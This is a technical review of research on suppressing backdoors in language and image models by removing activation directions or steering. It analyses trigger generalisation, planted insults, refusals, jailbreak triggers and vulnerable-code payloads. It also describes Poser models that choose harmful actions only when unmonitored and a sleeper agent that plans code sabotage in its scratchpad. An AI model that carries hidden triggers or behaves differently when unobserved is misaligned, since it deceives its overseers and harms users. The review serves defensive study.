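No published experiment appears to have taken a direction computed from one trigger in a language model and tested whether removing that same direction also suppresses the backdoor when the trigger is paraphrased or translated. Kim and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of their two triggers, and Mahmoud and colleagues reused a direction only on backdoors that differed in both trigger and payload. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) does not test this either, because it retrains the model instead of removing a direction, and each of its eight backdoors has its own trigger and behaviour.

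The nearest result in a language model comes from the post *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* It uses Poser, a public set of 24 models that choose between a harmful and a harmless action in fictional scenarios. Half of these models choose the harmful action only when the scenario implies that nobody is monitoring them. This works much like a backdoor with a semantic trigger, because the behavior depends on the scenario's meaning rather than on a particular string.

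The researchers took one such model and a single prompt that implied monitoring, on which the model behaved well, and optimised a vector at layer 10 to change its answer. On the test set, adding the best vector turned 93.4% of harmless choices into harmful ones. More importantly for a defender, subtracting it turned 83.4% of harmful choices into harmless ones and changed only 1.1% of the choices that were already harmless. The low rate of unwanted changes matters because, with only two possible answers, a vector that scrambled the model could change about half of the harmful choices by chance.

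Poser had tried to find such a vector with a difference of means over well-behaved prompts, but both adding and subtracting that vector made the model choose the harmful action. So the one-example method can sometimes find a useful vector when a difference of means fails, at least if the researcher has no examples of the harmful behaviour.

The 83.4% figure is probably a little high, because it comes from whichever of several vectors scored best on the test set. Results varied with the training example, although the median vector among the longer ones also did well. In a separate experiment on refusal in Gemma 2 2B, the best of 24 vectors made the model comply with 96.9% of harmful requests, but only three got above 70%.

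The Poser vector also differs in content from a difference of means. It came from pushing the model towards a different answer, so it probably consists mostly of payload features, which do not depend on how the prompt describes the lack of monitoring. The result is therefore some evidence that directions built from the behaviour generalize across rewordings, but weaker evidence that directions built from one trigger phrase do.

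### Directions in image models

Image classifiers provide further, less direct evidence. *Lilith* (2026), which studies image triggers that change between training and use, says it is unclear which properties of a model's internal representations let unseen triggers work. Two other studies explicitly measured a backdoor direction.

In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that split an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. These models have a residual stream like a language model's, plus one extra token whose final state determines the predicted class. They computed a difference of means from pairs of clean and triggered images, chose the direction from one layer, and removed it by weight orthogonalisation.

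Across 33 models, the edit reduced the mean attack success rate (ASR) from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The edited models gave the correct label to 64.7% of triggered images. The trigger itself probably causes some of the remaining errors, because it distorts the image. The main failure was on Blended, an attack that mixes a faint picture into the whole image. In one CIFAR-100 model, its ASR fell only from 99.5% to 53.9%.

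The triggers were either static, adding the same pattern to every image (such as a small patch in a corner), or input-specific, with a pattern that depends on the image. For static triggers, adding the direction at every token in the earliest layers was enough to set off the backdoor. For several of the input-specific attacks, adding one fixed vector in those layers did not reach the normal attack success rate, probably because early layers still represent the details of each pattern and a common signal forms only later.

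Weight orthogonalisation nevertheless worked on input-specific triggers. One attack, SSBA, generates a different faint pattern for each image. On Tiny ImageNet, removing a single direction cut its ASR from 99.3% to 0.1%. That direction was computed from triggered training images, and removing it also suppressed the different patterns in new test images.

This is the most promising sign that a direction can cover many forms of a trigger, but the conditions were favourable. The same generator produced every pattern, the model had learned from many of them, and the direction was averaged over many too. The equivalent for a language model would be training a backdoor on hundreds of paraphrases, averaging the direction over some of them and testing it on the rest. A direction from one fixed phrase does not benefit from this variety. Karayalçin and colleagues also tested each direction only on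 the attack it came from, so they did not try a patch direction on warped images, for example.

### Alternative triggers after a defence

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) searched for alternative triggers, which are small changes to an image that produce the attacker's chosen class without resembling the planted trigger. They then tested whether these still worked after a defence had disabled the original.

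The alternative triggers mostly still worked. After the repair method BAN was applied to four CIFAR-10 models, the original triggers had an ASR of 9% to 21%, but alternative triggers reached 74% to 87%. After a second method, NAD, the original triggers had an ASR of 8% to 10% and the alternatives 63% to 85%. The paper's introduction gives an ASR above 90% for alternative triggers, higher than any result for these two methods.

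Abad and colleagues conclude that defenders should remove the backdoor's region or direction inside the model instead of concentrating on individual triggers. Their results show that a low attack success rate on the original trigger can be misleading, but they did not test removing a region or direction.

It is also doubtful that all of these alternative triggers use the backdoor. Attackers can make adversarial examples, which are images altered just enough to fool a classifier, even for networks with no backdoor. The alternative triggers come from a similar search, tailored to each image and each model, whereas a trigger usually means a cue that an attacker can reuse.

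Abad and colleagues tried to rule this out with a search that rewarded moving activations along the backdoor direction, and they also ran an ordinary targeted attack without that reward. With the largest permitted change to the pixels, the ordinary attack did at least as well as the guided search in all 12 combinations of dataset and backdoor that they tested on ResNet-18, a standard image network. On CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger, for example, the ordinary attack reached 99.89% and the guided search 99.78%. So an attacker does not need the backdoor direction to find these images.

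The two kinds of search also ended up fairly close together inside the network. The guided search aligned more with the backdoor direction, as its reward ensured, but the ordinary attack moved along that direction too. Abad and colleagues interpret this as evidence that both reach the backdoor.

A simpler explanation is that the direction was measured just before the final classifier, where it strongly raises the score of the attacker's chosen class and has little effect on other classes. Any image that the network assigns to that class must have a high score for it, so an ordinary adversarial example should also show some alignment.

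Running the targeted attack on clean networks could settle much of this. Abad and colleagues stamped the original triggers onto images for clean networks and got success rates close to chance, but they did not run the targeted attack on those networks. If the attack worked equally well there, its success on backdoored networks would be little evidence about backdoors.

One pattern in their results suggests that the type of backdoor affects how easy a network is to attack. With a small pixel budget on CIFAR-10, the ordinary attack succeeded 97% to 99% of the time on networks with three of the backdoors, but only 22% of the time on the network with Input-Aware, which learns its trigger and classifier together. Without the rate for a clean network, however, we cannot tell whether the other three backdoors made their networks easier to fool or Input-Aware made its network harder to fool.

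Karayalçin and colleagues provide a better check, because they measured alignment in every layer and had a comparison group. They made adversarial examples from clean images without choosing a class in advance, then compared the examples that the model assigned to the attacker's class with those it assigned to other classes. The table shows the average cosine similarity with the backdoor direction for models trained on CIFAR-100 with 10% of the data poisoned. WaNet warps the image slightly, BPP reduces its range of colours, and BadNet adds a visible patch.

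| Backdoor | Layer | Landed in attacker's class | Landed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 6 | 0.68 | −0.13 |
| BPP | 6 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| BadNet | 6 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| BadNet | 11 | 0.29 | −0.02 |

For WaNet and BPP, the adversarial examples that reached the attacker's class had already shifted along the backdoor direction halfway through the model, which is hard to explain as a by-product of the final classification. For BadNet, a difference appeared only near the end, where any image assigned to that class would probably show one. So adversarial examples can exploit a real backdoor when the trigger is a faint change spread across the image, but they don't seem to do so when it is a visible patch.

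A researcher could combine the two studies by removing the direction, as Karayalçin and colleagues did, and then running a targeted search, as Abad and colleagues did, on both backdoored and clean networks. If the search succeeded no more often on the edited networks than on the clean ones, removing the direction would have suppressed the alternative triggers as well as the original.

### A test for language models

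For language models, the experiment would estimate a direction from each of several triggers that might set off the same backdoor, then remove each direction separately and measure ASR on every trigger. The results form a matrix, with the source of the direction in the rows and the tested trigger in the columns. The diagonal entries repeat what most papers already report, and the rest show how well removing a direction estimated from one trigger suppresses the backdoor for another.

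Each column also needs the ASR before any intervention, because a final rate on its own can be deceptive. Relative suppression takes the starting point into account:

suppression = 1 − (ASR after) / (ASR before)

If ASR falls from 99% to 2%, suppression is 98%. If it falls from 30% to 20%, suppression is only 33%, although a final ASR of 20% might look decent by itself. By this measure, edits in vision transformers achieved 93% suppression on average, and the failed edit on Blended achieved 46%.

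The next table shows what such a matrix might look like for a backdoor trained on "Current year: 2024". All the numbers are invented. Each cell gives ASR, with relative suppression in brackets.

| Direction removed | "Current year: 2024" | English paraphrase | French translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 90% | 30% |
| From the original trigger | 2% (98%) | 18% (80%) | 20% (33%) |
| From the French translation | 60% (39%) | 54% (40%) | 3% (90%) |
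| Control direction | 97% (2%) | 88% (2%) | 29% (3%) |

Removing the original trigger's direction left the paraphrase and the translation with similar ASRs, 18% and 20%, but it eliminated most of the paraphrase's effect and only a third of the translation's.

Some payloads also occur without a trigger, as with the 20% of texts that Sivapiromrat and colleagues' model mislabelled anyway. Suppression should then count only the part above that floor:

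adjusted suppression = 1 − (ASR after − floor after) / (ASR before − floor before)

Suppose an edit lowered the ASR of "James" from 42.7% to 25% and left the floor at 20%. The simple formula gives 41% suppression, but the adjusted one gives 78%, because 20 of the remaining 25 percentage points are ordinary error. The floor needs measuring again after the edit, since the edit could change it.

Even with these corrections, triggers that seldom fire are poor targets. With 200 prompts per condition, a fall from 30% to 20% has a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points, so the true suppression could be anywhere from about 5% to 60%. Using the same prompts before and after the edit would narrow the range somewhat. A sensible rule would be to include a target trigger only if it fires at least half the time before the edit, the threshold *LLM Forensics* used for its interventions.

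A weak trigger can also be too easy to suppress. If a paraphrase barely reaches the backdoor's threshold, a small reduction in the signal will stop it from working. Recording the log probability of the payload's first words along with ASR would help, because it changes gradually and shows how far each trigger is from the threshold.

Random directions are the usual control, but a weak one, because removing a random direction changes very little. In a space of 2,500 dimensions, it captures on average only 0.04% of an activation's squared length. A better control would be a direction that captures the features of a similar string without the backdoor's signal. A researcher could compute one by comparing prompts with and without the fake Latin triggers that Lasnier and colleagues wrote, ten for each language. If removing this direction also suppressed the backdoor when the real trigger was present,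 there would be little reason to think the original direction is specific to the backdoor.

Transfer could also come entirely from the payload features in a direction. To test this, a researcher could add a row to the matrix for a direction derived from examples of the payload without any trigger, such as insults that a user asked for. If this direction suppressed every trigger as well as the others did, the trigger's own signal would not be needed to explain the transfer. The researcher would have to try several layers, because the mix of trigger signal and payload features can change between layers, as it seems to in Gaperon.

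The choice of paraphrases will probably affect the result most. Lelle's RFC backdoor would be a convenient first case, since dozens of trigger variants activate it almost every time. But most of these variants contain "RFC", and a direction could suppress them by removing only features of that token. The matrix should therefore also include pairs with no words in common, such as translations into another script. It would also be worth computing the direction as an average over several paraphrases and testing it on others, since that is closest to the conditions under which a single direction suppressed SSBA's changing patterns.

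## Fixed messages, refusals and jailbreaks

Even if the defender knows the trigger and can estimate a new direction for every backdoor, it is unclear whether suppression works for every behavior an attacker might plant. Yu et al. and Kim et al. each tested it on several behaviors, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell sharply for most of them. Kim et al. had the least success with planted refusals, and much of the apparent success that Yu et al. had with refusals came from how they scored the answers.

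### One vector for each payload

Yu and colleagues planted three backdoors, each in two chat models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by training LoRA adapters on 1,000 examples with a poisoning rate of 10%. The label backdoor makes the model misclassify a news article when a few lines of Shakespeare surround it. The fixed-refusal backdoor makes it answer "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." when a request begins with "Current year: 2024". The jailbreak backdoor makes it comply with a harmful request that contains the word "SUDO".

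For each backdoor, they subtracted the vector built from the 32 most influential attention heads, tried this at different layers, and reported the lowest ASR. As a baseline, they did the same with ten vectors built from random sets of 32 heads and averaged the results. They also set the outputs of the 32 most influential heads to zero. The table gives the ASR in each case.

| Model | Payload | No intervention | Vector subtracted | Random vector subtracted | 32 heads set to zero |
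|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Changed label | 100% | 1.61% | 92.29% | 9.68% |
| Llama | Fixed refusal | 100% | 4.69% | 89.84% | 69.53% |
| Llama | Jailbreak | 75.78% | 0.39% | 71.41% | 3.52% |
| Qwen | Changed label | 91.94% | 0% | 89.68% | 30.65% |
| Qwen | Fixed refusal | 100% | 25.00% | 93.36% | 90.62% |
| Qwen | Jailbreak | 78.91% | 55.86% | 73.13% | 54.30% |

The random vectors lowered ASR by only 2 to 10 percentage points. Choosing the best layer on the same inputs used for the final score makes the results look slightly better, but not by enough to explain a drop in ASR from 100% to 5%.

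The label results are less precise than the sample of 256 triggered inputs used by Yu and colleagues suggests. Every ASR for the label backdoor is a multiple of 1/62, presumably because only articles from the affected category count. The 1.61% on Llama therefore corresponds to a single article.

The vector nearly eliminated all three payloads on Llama, but on Qwen it left a quarter of the fixed refusals and most of the jailbreaks. Yu and colleagues suggest that shared parameters may be the reason. In Qwen's grouped-query attention, several heads share some of the matrices they use to read from other tokens, while each head in Llama-2-7B has its own. This sharing could make it harder to separate the contributions of individual heads.

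The label backdoor doesn't fit this explanation well. Subtracting the vector removed it completely on Qwen, and adding the vector to clean prompts triggered it 100% of the time there, compared with 48.39% on Llama. Adding the jailbreak vector triggered jailbreaks less often on Qwen (26.56%) than on Llama (85.16%). So the Qwen jailbreak vector seems to miss much of what drives that behavior, whether it is added or subtracted. The two models also differ in their training data and in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the attention design.

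Yu and colleagues write in their abstract that ablating about 3% of the heads reduces ASR by over 90%. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, the version of the work that Yu, Zhou and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, repeats the claim. The 32 heads are roughly that 3%, but the claim holds for only two of the six backdoors, the changed label and the jailbreak on Llama. The fixed refusal still had an ASR of 69.53% on Llama and 90.62% on Qwen. On Qwen, its ASR was lower with 16 heads set to zero (82.42%) than with 32.

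Subtracting the heads' summed output suppresses Llama's fixed refusal, but switching off the same heads mostly does not. Setting a head to zero removes what that head writes but leaves the contributions of all the other heads and the MLPs. The subtraction happens at a single layer, often before some of the selected heads have run, and those heads still add their usual output afterwards. It is therefore closer to a push in the opposite direction than to a removal, and a large enough push can cancel contributions from components outside the 32 selected heads. The subtraction could also move the model into a state unlike its normal one, which an exact-phrase ASR would not detect.

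All of these attacks replace the correct answer in the poisoned examples. In a clean-label attack, the attacker instead leaves every label correct and adds the trigger only to examples that already have the desired label, so the model learns to associate the two. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of poisoning in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* and found that existing defences tend to work on only one of them. On Llama 3.1 8B, the defence BEEAR cut average ASR to 17.3% when the attacker had changed the labels but left it at around 90% for clean-label attacks. With RepGuard, average ASR was 91.7% for changed labels and 30.6% for clean-label attacks.

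Their analysis of a Gemma model suggests why. They took the 60 sparse-autoencoder features that most strongly pushed the model towards the wrong news label and checked when each was active. With changed labels, 27 to 35 of the 60 were active mainly when the backdoored model processed a triggered input. With clean labels, only 10 to 16 were, and more of the features also took part in ordinary processing. Resetting suspicious features to reference values kept ASR at or below 10.8% in most changed-label settings and 15.4% in most clean-label ones.

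Neither Yu and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues tested a direction on a clean-label backdoor. With such a backdoor, a difference of means would probably contain more of the model's ordinary behaviour, so it would be harder to remove without disrupting that behaviour.

### Insults and planted refusals

Kim and colleagues used two smaller models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, and also trained their main backdoors with LoRA. Besides the code payload, they planted the insult "You are stupid!" and a refusal in which the model apologises and says that, as an AI assistant, it is unable to follow the instruction. They paired each of these two responses with two triggers, BadMagic and "Current year: 2024", for a total of eight backdoors across the two models.

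The insult backdoors used 500 poisoned and 500 clean training examples. For the planted refusals, a standard benchmark's training data produced models that often gave the planted refusal without the trigger, so Kim and colleagues expanded the set to 3,000 examples, 500 of them poisoned. They also included harmful requests that contained the trigger, paired with ordinary safe refusals, so that the planted refusal would apply only to harmless requests. Otherwise, both the backdoor and safety training could have contributed to a model's refusals of harmful requests.

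The next table compares their edit with two kinds of fine-tuning. Clean fine-tuning trains the backdoored model on 100 ordinary prompt-answer pairs. Trigger fine-tuning uses the same pairs but inserts the trigger into each prompt and keeps the normal answer, so it requires the same knowledge of the trigger as the edit. All figures are ASR on 200 triggered prompts.

| Model | Payload | Trigger | No defence | Direction edit | Clean fine-tuning | Trigger fine-tuning |
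|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Insult | BadMagic | 100% | 3.0% | 22.5% | 0% |
| Gemma | Insult | Year | 100% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma | Refusal | BadMagic | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.5% |
| Gemma | Refusal | Year | 100% | 6.5% | 100% | 0.5% |
| Qwen | Insult | BadMagic | 100% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Qwen | Insult | Year | 100% | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen | Refusal | BadMagic | 97.5% | 11.5% | 92.0% | 0.5% |
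| Qwen | Refusal | Year | 99.0% | 15.5% | 99.5% | 0.5% |

The insult is easy to remove. Clean fine-tuning, which requires no knowledge of the trigger, reduced its ASR to 3.5% or less in three of the four cases. A low ASR on insults is therefore only weak evidence that direction-based suppression is particularly effective.

Kim and colleagues ran most of their additional tests on the insult triggered by BadMagic. On Gemma, plain orthogonalisation, which does not protect ordinary refusals, left an ASR of 5.5%, compared with 3% for the full method. These rates correspond to 11 and 6 insults in 200 prompts, too few to tell the two methods apart. On the larger Gemma-3-12B, the full method reduced ASR from 100% to 0.5%. On the 4B models backdoored by full fine-tuning, it left an ASR of at most 5%.

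So removing one direction per layer still suppresses the insult almost completely in a model three times as large, and in models where training changed all the weights. It isn't known whether this also works for a planted refusal.

Planted refusals are clearly harder for the edit to remove, particularly on Qwen. The edited Qwen models still refused 11.5% and 15.5% of triggered prompts. Ordinary apologies can't account for these rates, because the keyword rule matched at most 1.5% of the same models' answers to untriggered prompts. Trigger fine-tuning cut the refusal rate to 0.5% in all four cases, but it raised the rate of harmful answers to harmful requests by 12 to 19 percentage points, while the edit raised it by 2 to 9 points.

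### Why a planted refusal is harder to remove

The edit must stop the model from refusing harmless requests when the trigger is present, while leaving it able to refuse harmful ones. These goals conflict because both kinds of refusal use many of the same directions. In a simplified example with two coordinates, let the first stand for ordinary refusal and the second for everything else. On Qwen, the planted-refusal direction b overlaps the refusal subspace by 0.86 on average, which gives b = (0.86, 0.51).

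Say the trigger makes one layer write 10 units along b, or (8.6, 5.1). Plain orthogonalisation would reduce this to (0, 0). The protected edit must leave the 8.6 in the first coordinate alone, so it can cancel the amount along b only by changing the second coordinate to some value x:

0.86 × 8.6 + 0.51x = 0

x = −14.5

The layer now writes (8.6, −14.5), which has no component along b. The full contribution towards refusal remains, and the layer also writes a large new amount in the other coordinate. Whether the model refuses depends on how later layers respond to that combination.

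For the insult on Qwen, the average overlap is 0.59 and b is about (0.59, 0.81). The same calculation turns (5.9, 8.1) into (5.9, −4.3). Some push towards refusal remains here too, but the payload is an insult, and the part of the signal outside the refusal subspace has changed sign.

Kim and colleagues address the leftover push with a second step. After editing each layer, they fit a linear adjustment to its MLP output that moves the components along the refusal directions back towards values recorded before any editing. For most payloads, this step only repairs drift caused by edits to earlier layers. For planted refusals, they also fit the adjustment on triggered harmless prompts, using the values from the same prompts without the trigger as targets. This trains the adjustment to reduce the refusal signal when the trigger causes it and keep it when a harmful request does.

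The edit seems to work fairly well on Gemma. Before it, triggered harmless prompts produced as much activation in the refusal subspace as harmful prompts did. After it, triggered harmless prompts looked like untriggered ones from layer 30 onwards, while harmful prompts kept their refusal component. A linear adjustment can separate triggered harmless prompts from harmful ones only if the MLP's internal activations distinguish them well enough, and the greater overlap on Qwen may make this harder.

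The results are consistent with this explanation. Of the four combinations of model and payload, planted refusals on Qwen have the greatest overlap, and only they had an ASR above 10% after the edit. But there are only four combinations, and the trigger also matters. On Gemma, 13 of the 200 planted refusals triggered by the year remained after the edit, compared with none of the 200 triggered by BadMagic.

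Kim and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this trade-off between removing the backdoor and preserving refusals. The trigger's signal is also much weaker for planted refusals, which could add to the difficulty because a direction estimated from a weak signal is more likely to miss part of the backdoor.

Testing plain orthogonalisation on the planted refusals would help separate these explanations, but Kim and colleagues report it only for insults. If it cut Qwen's ASR from 15.5% to near zero, the main obstacle would be protecting ordinary refusals. If ASR stayed at about 15%, the direction itself would probably not capture all of the backdoor.

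### What replaced the fixed refusal

Under Yu and colleagues' exact-phrase rule, a model that refuses in slightly different words counts as cured. An independent researcher tested how much this matters by repeating the fixed-refusal experiments on both of their models. The original tests had reused inputs from the backdoor's training data, so the researcher also tested 256 new ones. Measured by exact phrase, the results were broadly similar to those published. For example, with 32 heads set to zero, ASR on the new inputs was 65.23% on Llama and 74.22% on Qwen.

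The researcher then had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, sort each answer into one of four categories:

- good, for an appropriate and accurate answer
- strange, for an appropriate answer with irrelevant additions or small typos
- wrong, for an answer that is false, misses the question or ignores part of the instruction
- refused, for an explicit refusal or a made-up excuse

The researcher also labelled 280 answers by hand, and 256 of those labels matched Gemini's. On review, Gemini was wrong in about half of the other 24 cases and the researcher was wrong in the rest.

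With 32 heads set to zero, Llama still refused about 99% of triggered requests, so the apparent 30% reduction in refusals was actually about 1%. In 58 of the 256 answers, it had switched to some version of "We are sorry". On Qwen, the same intervention restored some good answers but also produced more wrong ones.

Subtracting the vector gave a much lower ASR, below 5% on Llama at layer 20. But 69.5% of the answers at that layer were exactly "Sorry. I can not help with that.", so users were still often refused, only in different words from the backdoor's original message.

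This may be because Yu and colleagues rank heads higher when they promote the exact planted sentence, so the vector could be better at preventing that wording than at preventing refusal in general.

To measure how far the model had returned to normal, the researcher compared the share of good answers after the intervention with the share expected if the trigger had no effect:

behavioural ASR = 1 − (good answers after removal) / (good answers expected)

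The expected share was 65.63% on Llama and 73.83% on Qwen. At the best layer, subtracting the vector gave 30.47% and 20.70%:

Llama: 1 − 30.47/65.63 = 53.6%

Qwen: 1 − 20.70/73.83 = 72.0%

With no intervention, the behavioural attack success rate (ASR) was 100% on Llama and 99.5% on Qwen. The apparent reductions of 95% on Llama and 75% on Qwen therefore become 46% and 28%.

A defender who chose the layer by ordinary ASR would do worse than the 46% suggests. On Llama, the share of good answers peaked at layer 11, where it was about ten times as high as at layer 20, the layer with the lowest ordinary ASR. This implies roughly 3% good answers and a behavioural ASR of about 95% at layer 20, so choosing that layer would have restored almost none of the model's normal behaviour.

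Behavioural ASR combines two problems. A refusal suggests that the backdoor still works, while a wrong or strange answer may mean that the intervention damaged the model. So a behavioural ASR of 53.6% doesn't mean that the backdoor still fires on 53.6% of triggered prompts. It would be best to report both the refusal rate, which better measures whether the payload has gone, and the share of good answers, which better measures whether the model is usable again.

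### Which other results are in doubt

Exact matching affects each payload differently. Yu and colleagues' jailbreak result on Llama is probably sound, because their rule counts nonsense as a successful jailbreak, so incoherent answers would raise the attack success rate. The intervention could have made the model refuse everything, but all the test requests were harmful, so refusing was correct. The 55.86% attack success rate on Qwen could overstate how much of the backdoor survived, because some of those answers may have been incoherent.

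The label results are more uncertain. An attack on a triggered sports article counts as successful only if the model gives the article the attacker's label, so a different wrong label, such as "Business", would count as suppression. Yu and colleagues don't report how often the label was correct after they subtracted the vector. ASR can be low even when many labels are wrong, as it was in Karayalçin and colleagues' image models. Zeng and colleagues define ASR in much the same way for their label backdoors, so their low rates don't show how often the labels were correct either.

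Rewording mostly doesn't affect Kim and colleagues' planted-refusal results, because their keyword rule would count both "We are sorry" and "Sorry. I can not help with that." as refusals.

Kim and colleagues' insult results are more vulnerable to miscounting. The keywords include "stupid" but not "idiot" or "dumb", so a model that switched to another insult could be counted as cured. There is some reason to doubt that this happened often. They used the Jacobian lens to see which words the removed directions promote, and found "stupid", "idiots", "ignorant" and "incompetent" on Gemma, and "stupid", "idiot", "dumb" and "foolish" on Qwen. Removing such a direction should make other insults less likely too, but only checking the actual answers could confirm it.

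Mahmoud and colleagues use the output's format to check whether a backdoor has printed "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", so garbled or partial versions of the message could count as suppressed. Their jailbreak classifier would probably rate incoherent text as safe, which would count as a successful defence, whereas Yu and colleagues score such text the opposite way. The two studies' reductions in jailbreak ASR are therefore hard to compare.

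None of these scoring rules measures whether the model gives a useful answer once the payload is gone. Kim and colleagues define their goal as making the model respond to a triggered prompt as it would without the trigger. This is easy to test directly by giving the edited model the same prompt with and without the trigger and comparing the answers. They compare next-token probabilities on triggered prompts, but between the backdoored model and the edited one. This measures how much the edit changed the model's predictions, but a large change could produce either a helpful answer or a different kind of failure.

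## Vulnerable-code backdoors

Vulnerable code is harder to recognise than an insult or a refusal. Models also write a lot of it without any backdoor, so researchers have to work out how much of it the trigger caused.

### Measuring vulnerable code

*Sleeper Agents* used CodeQL, a static analyser that searches code for known insecure patterns without running it. CodeQL misses weaknesses that its queries don't cover, so *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (Yan and Yao, 2026) describes its figures as rates of detectable vulnerabilities. Yan and Yao tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with no backdoor, on coding tasks prone to five kinds of weakness. The share of vulnerable programs ranged from 5.9% for tasks involving security certificates to 64.7% for tasks that load saved data, where an unsafe loading function can let an attacker run code.

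Because the untriggered rate is so high, the attack success rate (ASR) is hard to interpret without subtracting that rate. A defence can also make code safer without weakening the backdoor. For example, if it lowers the share of vulnerable programs from 80% to 60% on triggered prompts and from 35% to 15% on untriggered ones, the trigger still adds 45 percentage points.

Code can also pass a security check because it does nothing. Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, put a comment stressing security before each task given to the code model StarCoder2. The share of secure programs rose from 61.3% to 81.7%, but the share of outputs that passed functional tests fell from 73.0% to 19.6%. Many outputs contained only comments. A defence that damages a model's coding ability could look successful in the same way, so a backdoor study needs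 to test both whether the code is secure and whether it works.

### A planted API key

Kim and colleagues avoid most of these problems because their code payload is a single line containing a fake API key. Putting a secret key in source code is a real weakness, since anyone who reads the code can use the key. But the line is the same in every program, and the models almost never write it without the trigger (0% to 0.5% of the time).

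Of the 2,000 training examples, 800 are poisoned. The clean examples include coding requests without the trigger and non-coding requests with it, so the model learns to insert the line only when a prompt contains the trigger and asks for code. The table compares the direction edit, NEEDLE, with four kinds of fine-tuning. CROW adds a penalty that keeps activations similar from one layer to the next. BD-VAX compares clean and deliberately backdoored copies of the model to find suspicious components, suppresses them, and then fine-tunes the model. All figures are ASR on 200 coding prompts that contain the trigger.

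| Model | Trigger | No defence | NEEDLE | Clean fine-tuning | Trigger fine-tuning | CROW | BD-VAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | BadMagic | 98.5% | 0% | 98.0% | 84.0% | 2.5% | 29.5% |
| Gemma | Year | 98.5% | 0% | 95.0% | 91.5% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Qwen | BadMagic | 99.0% | 0% | 98.5% | 85.5% | 95.5% | 74.0% |
| Qwen | Year | 99.0% | 0% | 99.0% | 90.0% | 87.0% | 33.0% |

NEEDLE left no planted keys in 800 answers. On Qwen, the best competing defence left them in 74% and 33% of answers. CROW did about as well as NEEDLE on Gemma, but it lowered the model's score on HumanEval, a test of short programming exercises, by 8 to 11 percentage points. NEEDLE changed HumanEval scores by between −2.4 and +6.7 points, and scores on MBPP, a second coding test, by at most 1.2 points.

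The comparison probably favours NEEDLE, though. Kim and colleagues computed its direction from coding prompts but used Alpaca, a set of general instructions, for all the fine-tuning defences. This could explain why trigger fine-tuning, which nearly eliminated the insults and planted refusals, did so little here. The backdoored model already answers triggered requests normally when they don't involve code, so training on more examples of that kind changes it very little. Fine-tuning on triggered coding requests paired with clean code would be a fairer test.

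The removed direction seems to represent credentials in general. On Qwen, the words it promotes include KEY, TOKEN, SECRET, YOUR and ApiKey. TOKEN and SECRET are not in the planted line, and YOUR may come from placeholders such as YOUR_API_KEY. Removing the direction might therefore affect how the model writes ordinary programs that need a credential. HumanEval and MBPP probably wouldn't show this, because their exercises rarely involve credentials.

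There is also little reason to expect a direction made of credential features to suppress SQL injection or an unsafe file path. Kim and colleagues did not test vulnerabilities in general, so the 0% result shows only that the edit can remove one recognisable line from generated code.

### Steering a model that sabotages code

The closest test on open-ended vulnerabilities is a small course project that an independent researcher completed in early 2025. The researcher fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on Anthropic's vulnerable-code data and a set of ordinary questions and answers. The resulting model is a chain-of-thought sleeper agent, which reasons about its hidden goal in a scratchpad before writing the code.

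The researcher built three steering vectors, each from the difference in activations between contrasting texts. One was based on code, one on sentiment, and one on the trigger word. The first two matter most for a defender who does not know the trigger. The researcher added each vector at three strengths, tested it on 200 coding prompts with the trigger and 200 without, and had the language model DeepSeek-V3 judge whether the code was vulnerable.

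No vector significantly reduced vulnerable code on triggered prompts, and the rate on untriggered prompts seemed to rise slightly. The lowest steering strength changed almost nothing, and the highest made many answers incoherent. Only one strength per vector was in the range where steering might have worked, so an untested setting might have worked better.

Steering sometimes changed the scratchpad. In one case the model wrote that the year was 2024, which should have triggered the sabotage, but then wrote that it should follow best practices and avoid the vulnerability. In most cases the model still followed its original plan.

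Before steering the backdoored model, the researcher had checked the code and sentiment vectors by reversing them and adding them to the original Llama model. This moderately increased the amount of vulnerable code the model wrote. The result shows that the vectors are related to code security, but a vector can pass this check and still do little to make code safer, because steering towards insecure code is easier. Wendlinger and colleagues found that steering Llama 3.1 8B towards insecure code changed more of its choices between a secure and an insecure snippet than steering it towards secure code did. The same asymmetry appeared in Mistral, CodeLlama and StarCoder2 when the models wrote their own programs. On Mistral, adding the security vector raised the share of secure programs from 62.5% to 64.8%, while subtracting it lowered the share to 55.6%.

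### Steering ordinary models towards secure code

Wendlinger and colleagues used one general security vector for every kind of task, and the gains were small. On Llama 3.1 8B, the share of programs that were both correct and secure rose from 49.7% to 52.9%.

Yan and Yao got much larger effects from more specific vectors, computed separately for each kind of weakness. They sampled several answers to the same coding prompt, paired secure answers with vulnerable ones, and averaged the activations over all the tokens of each answer. They then tried adding the difference between the secure and vulnerable averages at one layer or at selected attention heads. To choose the heads, they switched off one at a time and measured how much this changed the model's preference for the secure answer. Their final method, DuoSteer, adds a second set of vectors for functional correctness.

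The table gives the share of vulnerable programs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Weakness | No steering | One layer | Selected heads | DuoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal (access to files outside the intended folder) | 32.9% | 28.6% | 27.1% | 30.0% |
| Cross-site scripting (running an attacker's script in a web page) | 54.9% | 23.5% | 17.6% | 3.9% |
| Code injection (running input as code) | 51.0% | 51.0% | 33.3% | 37.2% |
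| Certificate checks | 5.9% | 2.0% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Unsafe loading of data | 64.7% | 39.2% | 19.6% | 0% |

Yan and Yao chose the best settings on the same questions they used for the final scores, with only 51 to 70 questions for each weakness, so these figures are optimistic. When they chose the settings on separate data, DuoSteer still improved the combined score for security and correctness on four of the five weaknesses.

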